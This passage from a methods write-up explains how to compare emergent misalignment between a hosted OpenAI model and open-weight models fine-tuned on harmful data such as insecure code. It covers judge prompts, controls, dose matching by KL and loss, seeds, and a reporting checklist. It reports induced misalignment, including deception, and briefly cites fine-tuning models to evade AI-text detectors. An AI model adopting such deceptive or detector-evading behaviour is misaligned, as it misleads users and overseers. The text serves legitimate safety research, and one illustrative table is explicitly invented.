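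Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates, provided that the same judge scores both models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* re-scored 509,453 answers with five cut-offs, and the direction of its main effect stayed the same in more than 96% of cases. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, two judges from different companies ranked the eight models in the same order.

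A shared judge can still make the same mistake about both models. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026), a LessWrong post, Yixiong Hao and David Andrews argue that the standard judge prompt counts answers as emergent misalignment when they aren't. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on each of several ordinary datasets, including medicine, finance, customer support and fiction. They asked the 48 questions fixed in advance for the original study, 15 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers.

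Hao and Andrews read the answers marked as misaligned and found that many showed what they call spillover from the training domain, which they distinguish from a general shift towards a misaligned personality. The model trained on fiction replied to a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and models trained on structured output replied to ordinary questions in JSON or SQL. Hao and Andrews gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to count only the general shift.

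The new prompt lowered the rates considerably. It excluded the JSON and SQL replies and finance-model answers that were merely poor medical advice. The finance and fiction models still showed a trace of misalignment on some types of question, and structured output showed a weak signal, less than 10% above the starting model in one category. Hao and Andrews plot the rates before and after but don't give the size of the reduction. They checked samples by hand but didn't measure the new judge's accuracy against human labels, so the new prompt may also have excluded some real misalignment.

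Spillover isn't always a large part of the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on dangerous sports advice had nothing to do with sport. Jan Betley replied to Hao and Andrews that spillover matters more for comparing the strength of emergent misalignment between models than for showing that it exists. It therefore matters when comparing a hosted model with an open one. If one of them replies in code more often, a judge that penalises code will make it look more misaligned.

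The measured misalignment also depends on the kind of question. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure GPT-4o did worse than the secure version by 23.1 points on a deception test, 13.4 on their sentence completions and 1.0 on refusing harmful requests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* crossed three topics with four kinds of request: advice, tutoring, critique and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new kind of request. Prompts that left more room for a plausible harmful answer also produced more misalignment. A model trained on bad advice will therefore look worse on a test made up of requests for advice than on one made up of requests for summaries.

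### Why both sides need a control

A control, such as a model trained on secure code, should ideally learn from good replies to the same prompts as the harmful model. With one on each side, the researcher can compare the effect of the harmful content in the hosted and open models:

(hosted harmful − hosted control) − (open harmful − open control)

Both the hosted model and the open-weight reproduction need their own control, because the side effects of fine-tuning depend on the model and on how strongly it was trained. The starting model can't replace the control. GPT-4o's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 75.5% before fine-tuning, 83.0% after fine-tuning on secure code (the control) and 63.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The insecure-code model scored 12.0 points below the starting model but 19.5 points below the control.

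Most controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* changed very little, with an average misalignment shift of −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the harmful versions. Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code shifted by 0.28, but no other control exceeded 0.09. Without that control, a researcher would have attributed all of Ministral's misalignment after insecure code to the security flaws. Secure code was the only control dataset that didn't reuse the harmful dataset's prompts, so the different prompts may have contributed to the shift.

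The choice of harmless data also matters. Gupta and colleagues' two harmless but odd datasets produced misalignment rates of about 5%, similar to the 4.0% they cite for a model trained on misaligned code. Training on good answers to ordinary prompts tests whether fine-tuning itself does damage, while training on odd but harmless answers tests whether any unusual data would have the same effect.

Fine-tuning should also change the control model as much as the insecure-code model, which identical settings don't guarantee. If the model already writes secure code well, it has less to learn from secure examples, so they may change it less than insecure ones. Comparing the two fine-tuned models' coherence and general ability gives a rough check, and measuring each one's KL divergence from the starting model gives a finer one where it is available.

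Controls increase the number of answers needed, because the comparison combines the sampling errors of four rates instead of two. If both controls give almost no misaligned answers, the increase is small. If 5% of their answers are misaligned, detecting a 2-percentage-point difference between the two effects takes about 4,100 answers from each of the four models.

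## How do you run and report a matched comparison?

A matched comparison needs at least two hosted jobs and a series of open runs at different learning rates. The researcher measures the dose of every run and finds the open learning rates that give the same dose as the hosted jobs. They then compare the two models' behaviour at those rates and over the rest of the range.

### Before any training

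Both models need the same training examples, held-out examples and system prompt, and as far as possible a loss that counts the same parts of each conversation. The chat template is easy to get wrong on the open-weight side. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on 168,574 medical questions with two independently written sets of training software, to see whether comparing them would expose bugs. One set at first used a generic chat layout instead of the one Qwen3 had learned. Its training metrics looked healthy, but correcting the layout changed the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic bugs. That change was equal to about a tenth of the loss reduction over the whole epoch, from 3.67 to 2.16.

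Tran and Dang recommend two checks. The first, which takes less work, is to compute the untrained model's held-out loss with both programs and confirm that the two values agree almost exactly. The second is to compare the token sequences for the same examples, which caught the layout error that the first check missed. OpenAI doesn't show its token sequences, so the researcher can check only the open side. They can print a few formatted examples, mark the tokens that count toward the loss, and compare the result with the output of the model developer's own template.

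Another bug left the LoRA adapter out of the evaluation, so the held-out loss stayed at its untrained level no matter how long training ran. A KL divergence of exactly zero from the starting model would point to the same mistake.

### The hosted jobs

The researcher trains the hosted model on the harmful data and on a harmless control, each at two or more learning-rate multipliers, keeping the data, epochs and batch size fixed. Two multipliers, two datasets and two seeds make eight jobs. Two more jobs help in interpreting the loss. One uses a tiny multiplier to measure the starting loss, and the other trains for a long time to show how low the held-out loss can go.

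For every job, the researcher should keep the loss at each step, the held-out loss, the sampled answers and whatever log probabilities the service returns. They should also report jobs that OpenAI's safety tests block, since leaving these out can make the hosted model look less harmful than it is. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* trained models to say which of two summaries they had written, using random labels, before or after training them on data that causes misalignment. OpenAI blocked every GPT-4.1 model trained this way, so the paper has these results only for the two open models.

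### The open runs

Only the learning rate should change between the open-weight runs. Rates of 2e-5, 5e-5, 1e-4, 2e-4 and 5e-4 would cover a 25-fold range, and a range under tenfold risks missing the rate that matches the hosted model. Ideally, the weakest run barely learns the task and the strongest starts to lose coherence.

Saved checkpoints add many points to the curve with little extra compute, but a checkpoint isn't equivalent to a shorter run. Halfway through a run with linear decay, the model has already had 75% of the cumulative learning rate but hasn't taken the small final steps that usually stabilize the loss. Checkpoints can show the shape of the curve, but the match itself should use finished runs.

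The researcher then computes the dose measures for both models on the same held-out examples, with the same truncation of any KL estimate.

### Finding the matching learning rate

These numbers are invented. The three open-weight runs are the closest to the match from a wider sweep. The loss column shows each run's drop in held-out loss as a share of the same model's largest drop in a long run.

| Run | KL from starting model | Share of largest fall in loss | Misaligned answers |
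|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.15 | 60% | 20% |
| Open, 5e-5 | 0.06 | 50% | 2% |
| Open, 1e-4 | 0.12 | 62% | 6% |
| Open, 2e-4 | 0.24 | 70% | 12% |

The hosted KL lies between those of the open runs at 1e-4 and 2e-4. KL doubles when the learning rate doubles, so the match is at 1e-4 × 0.15/0.12, or 1.25e-4. The hosted fall in loss lies between the open runs at 5e-5 and 1e-4, and is 10/12 of the way from 50% to 62%. Because the rates are a factor of two apart, it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic scale:

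matching rate = 5e-5 × 2^(10/12) ≈ 8.9e-5

The two measures differ by about 40% and neither is correct by default, so the researcher should report both, with the open model's behaviour at each. The open model gives misaligned answers about 5% of the time at 8.9e-5 (matched on loss) and 8% at 1.25e-4 (matched on KL), compared with 20% for the hosted model. The hosted model is more misaligned on either match, and even the open run at 2e-4, which had a larger dose on both measures, reached only 12%. If the hosted rate had been 7%, the hosted model would look more misaligned when matched on loss and less misaligned when matched on KL. The researcher should then report that the experiment doesn't show which model is more misaligned.

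Measurement error widens the range. If the hosted KL could be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.17, and the fall in loss anywhere between 57% and 63%, the match lies between about 7.5e-5 and 1.4e-4, and the open model's misalignment is between 4% and 9%. A template error like the one Tran and Dang found would shift the match further. If it moved the hosted loss figure by ten points either way, the match would be at 5e-5 or 2e-4.

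Interpolated behaviour is only a prediction, so the researcher should train the open model at both matching rates and measure its behaviour. If the hosted value falls outside the sweep, they should extend the sweep instead of extrapolating.

When the two models are matched on loss, the open model has a lower KL, only about 0.11, so it learned as much of the data as the hosted model with a smaller change in its outputs. This may be a real difference between the models, or the two KL estimates may have different errors.

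The scores published by Marquardt and Brule can be used to interpolate a matching learning rate. With 100 training examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.8%. The 8-bit Llama-3.2-1B scored 77.5% at a learning rate of 2e-4 and 95.1% at 1e-3, so it would match GPT-4o-mini at about 6.7e-4. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.4% and 96.2% at the same two rates, so it would match at about 6.8e-4.

### How much repetition?

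A difference between two models means little until we know how much two runs of the same model differ. Tran and Dang found that held-out losses from their two programs differed by 0.13% on average, but they used one seed throughout and acknowledge that they can't say whether this is small compared with ordinary variation between runs.

Behaviour can vary enough between seeds to reverse a result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0.33 points worse after insecure code than after secure code with one seed (p = 0.057), and 0.37 points better with the other (p = 0.038). Three seeds per setting is a reasonable minimum near the match, and one may be enough at the ends of the sweep. It is best to find the matching rate separately for each seed and report the spread.

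The number of different test questions also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of learning-rate schedules, the largest alignment gap in favour of a lower-loss run shrank from 9.9 points with 24 general user questions to 4.1 with 200.

### How current papers set training strength

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists differences in fine-tuning configurations as one reason results are hard to compare across studies. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, from June 2026, takes a typical approach to choosing these configurations. It trains GPT-4.1 for one epoch with automatic settings, and trains its open models with Turner and colleagues' recipe, which uses rsLoRA and a learning rate of 1e-5. It uses five seeds, more than most papers, but doesn't match fine-tuning strength between GPT-4.1 and the open models.

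The missing match hardly affects the paper's main results, which compare treatments within one model. On GPT-4.1, for example, each of four kinds of further training cut average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. One of the four, which taught the model to recognise its own summaries, was the weakest on Qwen2.5-32B. The missing match matters when comparing that result with GPT-4.1's, because GPT-4.1 may simply have had stronger training at that stage.

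Some papers report the hosted job more fully. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives the exact GPT-4.1 version, one epoch, a learning-rate multiplier of 2, a batch size of 4 and four seeds per dataset. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) also gives the number of examples (142,860), the batch size OpenAI reported (95) and the total trained tokens (59.3 million). Its open-weight runs each processed 32.8 million tokens, so the amount of text matches across the open models but not between them and GPT-4.1 mini.

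Those figures also suggest how OpenAI sets batch size automatically. The old rule of 0.2% of the dataset would have given 286, above the service's limit of 256. A batch size of 95 gives about 1,504 steps. The original insecure-code job took 1,500 steps at the reported default batch size, and so did the 4,000-example GPT-3.5 job described on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI may therefore set the batch size to give about 1,500 steps in total, using a batch size of 1 for datasets too small to reach that. Three jobs are thin evidence, but this gives a first guess at the batch size for papers that report only automatic settings.

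A failed transfer is hard to interpret without a dose measure. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) fine-tunes models to paraphrase text repeatedly until detectors classify it as human-written. This worked on Llama and Qwen models but not on GPT-4.1-nano, which was trained through OpenAI's service. The paper suggests that OpenAI may mix in alignment data or procedures of its own. The training may also have been weaker, and a second job at a higher learning-rate multiplier would help to test that.

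Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) came closest to matching dose between hosted and open models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained GPT-4o and four open models to sound warmer, then tested whether the models made more factual errors. They trained the open models at a learning rate of 1e-5 and, after preliminary experiments, chose a learning-rate multiplier of 0.25 for GPT-4o to approximate that rate. They measured warmth at several checkpoints, using GPT-2 to compute how much more likely each answer was after phrases like "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". GPT-4o's warmth rose across checkpoints in a similar way to the open models', and they took this as confirmation of the multiplier.

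Matching the models on warmth is a good design because warmth is the trained behaviour and errors are the outcome, so the match isn't circular. Across the five models, errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. But the paper compares the models at the second epoch, when warmth gains had mostly levelled off, so runs of quite different strength could look alike. Its curves show normalised warmth, which may hide differences in the absolute level. The paper also states that OpenAI fine-tunes all of GPT-4o's parameters, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it does.

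Matching on loss or KL is more common in work that uses only open models. Zhang and colleagues compare runs of one model at similar loss, and Shenfeld and colleagues plot forgetting against KL for dozens of hyperparameter settings.

| Work | How it handles training strength | What the design supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* | automatic settings and an earlier recipe | comparisons within each model |
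| Marquardt and Brule | same epochs and batch size, three open learning rates | a rough match, where scores are below the ceiling |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | similar growth of the trained behaviour | comparisons of side effects between models, less reliable at the plateau |
| Zhang and colleagues | similar training loss | comparisons of schedules on one model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | outcome plotted against KL | comparisons of training methods on one model |

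### Do different models have a common dose?

One objection is that no dose measure means the same thing in two different models. The same KL may reflect a change of tone in one model and a change of values in the other, and a model that starts closer to the data has less to learn. There may then be no fact about whether GPT-4o and Qwen were trained equally strongly, and no correct learning rate to find. In the invented example, matching on KL and matching on loss could give different learning rates even if both were measured perfectly.

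The objection holds for exact matches, but comparing whole dose-response curves doesn't require one. Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, the dose needed for a given effect, from its efficacy, the largest effect it can produce at any dose. Changing the unit of dose stretches or shifts the curve horizontally but doesn't change its height. Suppose the wider sweep in the example shows that the open model becomes incoherent above 2e-4 and is never more than 12% misaligned before that. Then no choice of dose measure could make the two models equal, because the hosted model reached 20% while still coherent.

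Researchers can also leave out the dose and plot misalignment against performance on the trained task. Shenfeld and colleagues made a similar plot for forgetting. For each training method, they drew a line through the runs that no other run beat on the new task without forgetting more. This compares the best trade-offs each method can reach and doesn't depend on the choice of a single learning rate.

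The choice of horizontal axis still matters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network on two different sets of correct labels for the same task. The two sets gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but the same curve when they plotted forgetting against KL. A difference on one axis can therefore vanish on another, which is a reason to publish both plots.

Some difficulties remain even with curves. A hosted curve may have only two or three finished jobs, and the safety tests may block the strongest jobs. If both curves are still rising where the data end, their maximum heights are unknown. A claim such as "the hosted model is three times as misaligned after equal training" also needs a common dose, though the claim that one model reaches a level the other never reaches does not.

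### What to save before the hosted models close

New hosted jobs have to start by 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on 14 January.

The job records, loss files, and training and validation files are small, so it makes sense to keep them all. Nobody will be able to ask these models new questions later, so the researcher should sample from the starting model, the harmful model and the control on far more prompts than the current study needs, including held-out training prompts, ordinary requests and several misalignment benchmarks. They should keep the log probabilities, system prompt, sampling settings and full text of the answers, so that others can score the text again when today's judges are no longer available.

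A training job reports the loss on its validation file, so unlike the chat service, it can score text that the user supplies. The researcher can sample a few hundred replies from the starting model at a temperature of 1, so that tokens appear at the model's actual probabilities. These replies serve as the validation file for two jobs with a negligible learning-rate multiplier, one run on the starting model and the other on the fine-tuned model. By the definition of KL divergence, the fine-tuned model's validation loss minus the starting model's estimates KL(starting‖fine-tuned) per token. Tokens from the chat template may distort the estimate slightly. To check the method, the researcher can run the starting model's job twice, which should give a difference near zero.

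After the shutdown, researchers can still match on loss if the loss file was published. If the answers were stored, researchers can also score them in new ways and compare them with open models' answers to the same prompts. A study that published only one job, run on automatic settings, will show the result at just one fine-tuning strength, so readers won't know how the result changes with strength. Microsoft's existing customers can run more jobs for a few months longer, though perhaps with a different training recipe.

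Researchers can test the matching procedure itself on services that disclose their settings, such as Tinker from Thinking Machines, though they can't use these services to study GPT-4o. One person trains an open model at a secret learning rate and shares only what OpenAI would have returned. A colleague then tries to recover the rate by training another copy of the same model to match. If the estimates are often wrong by a factor of three, a real hosted match is probably no more accurate.

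### Reporting checklist

- the exact versions of both models, and the dates of the hosted jobs
- the number of examples, epochs, batch size, steps, multiplier and seed of every hosted job, copied from its record, including blocked jobs
- the open model's learning rate, schedule, rank, alpha, actual factor on BA, adapted layers and numerical precision
- the chat template, and which tokens count toward the loss
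- starting and final held-out loss for both models, with the loss files
- the direction, prompts and truncation of any KL estimate
- the matching learning rate under each dose measure, with its spread across seeds
- the outcome at each matching rate and over the whole sweep, for the harmful data and the control
- whether the conclusion changes anywhere in the matched range
- the raw answers, with the judge's version and prompt
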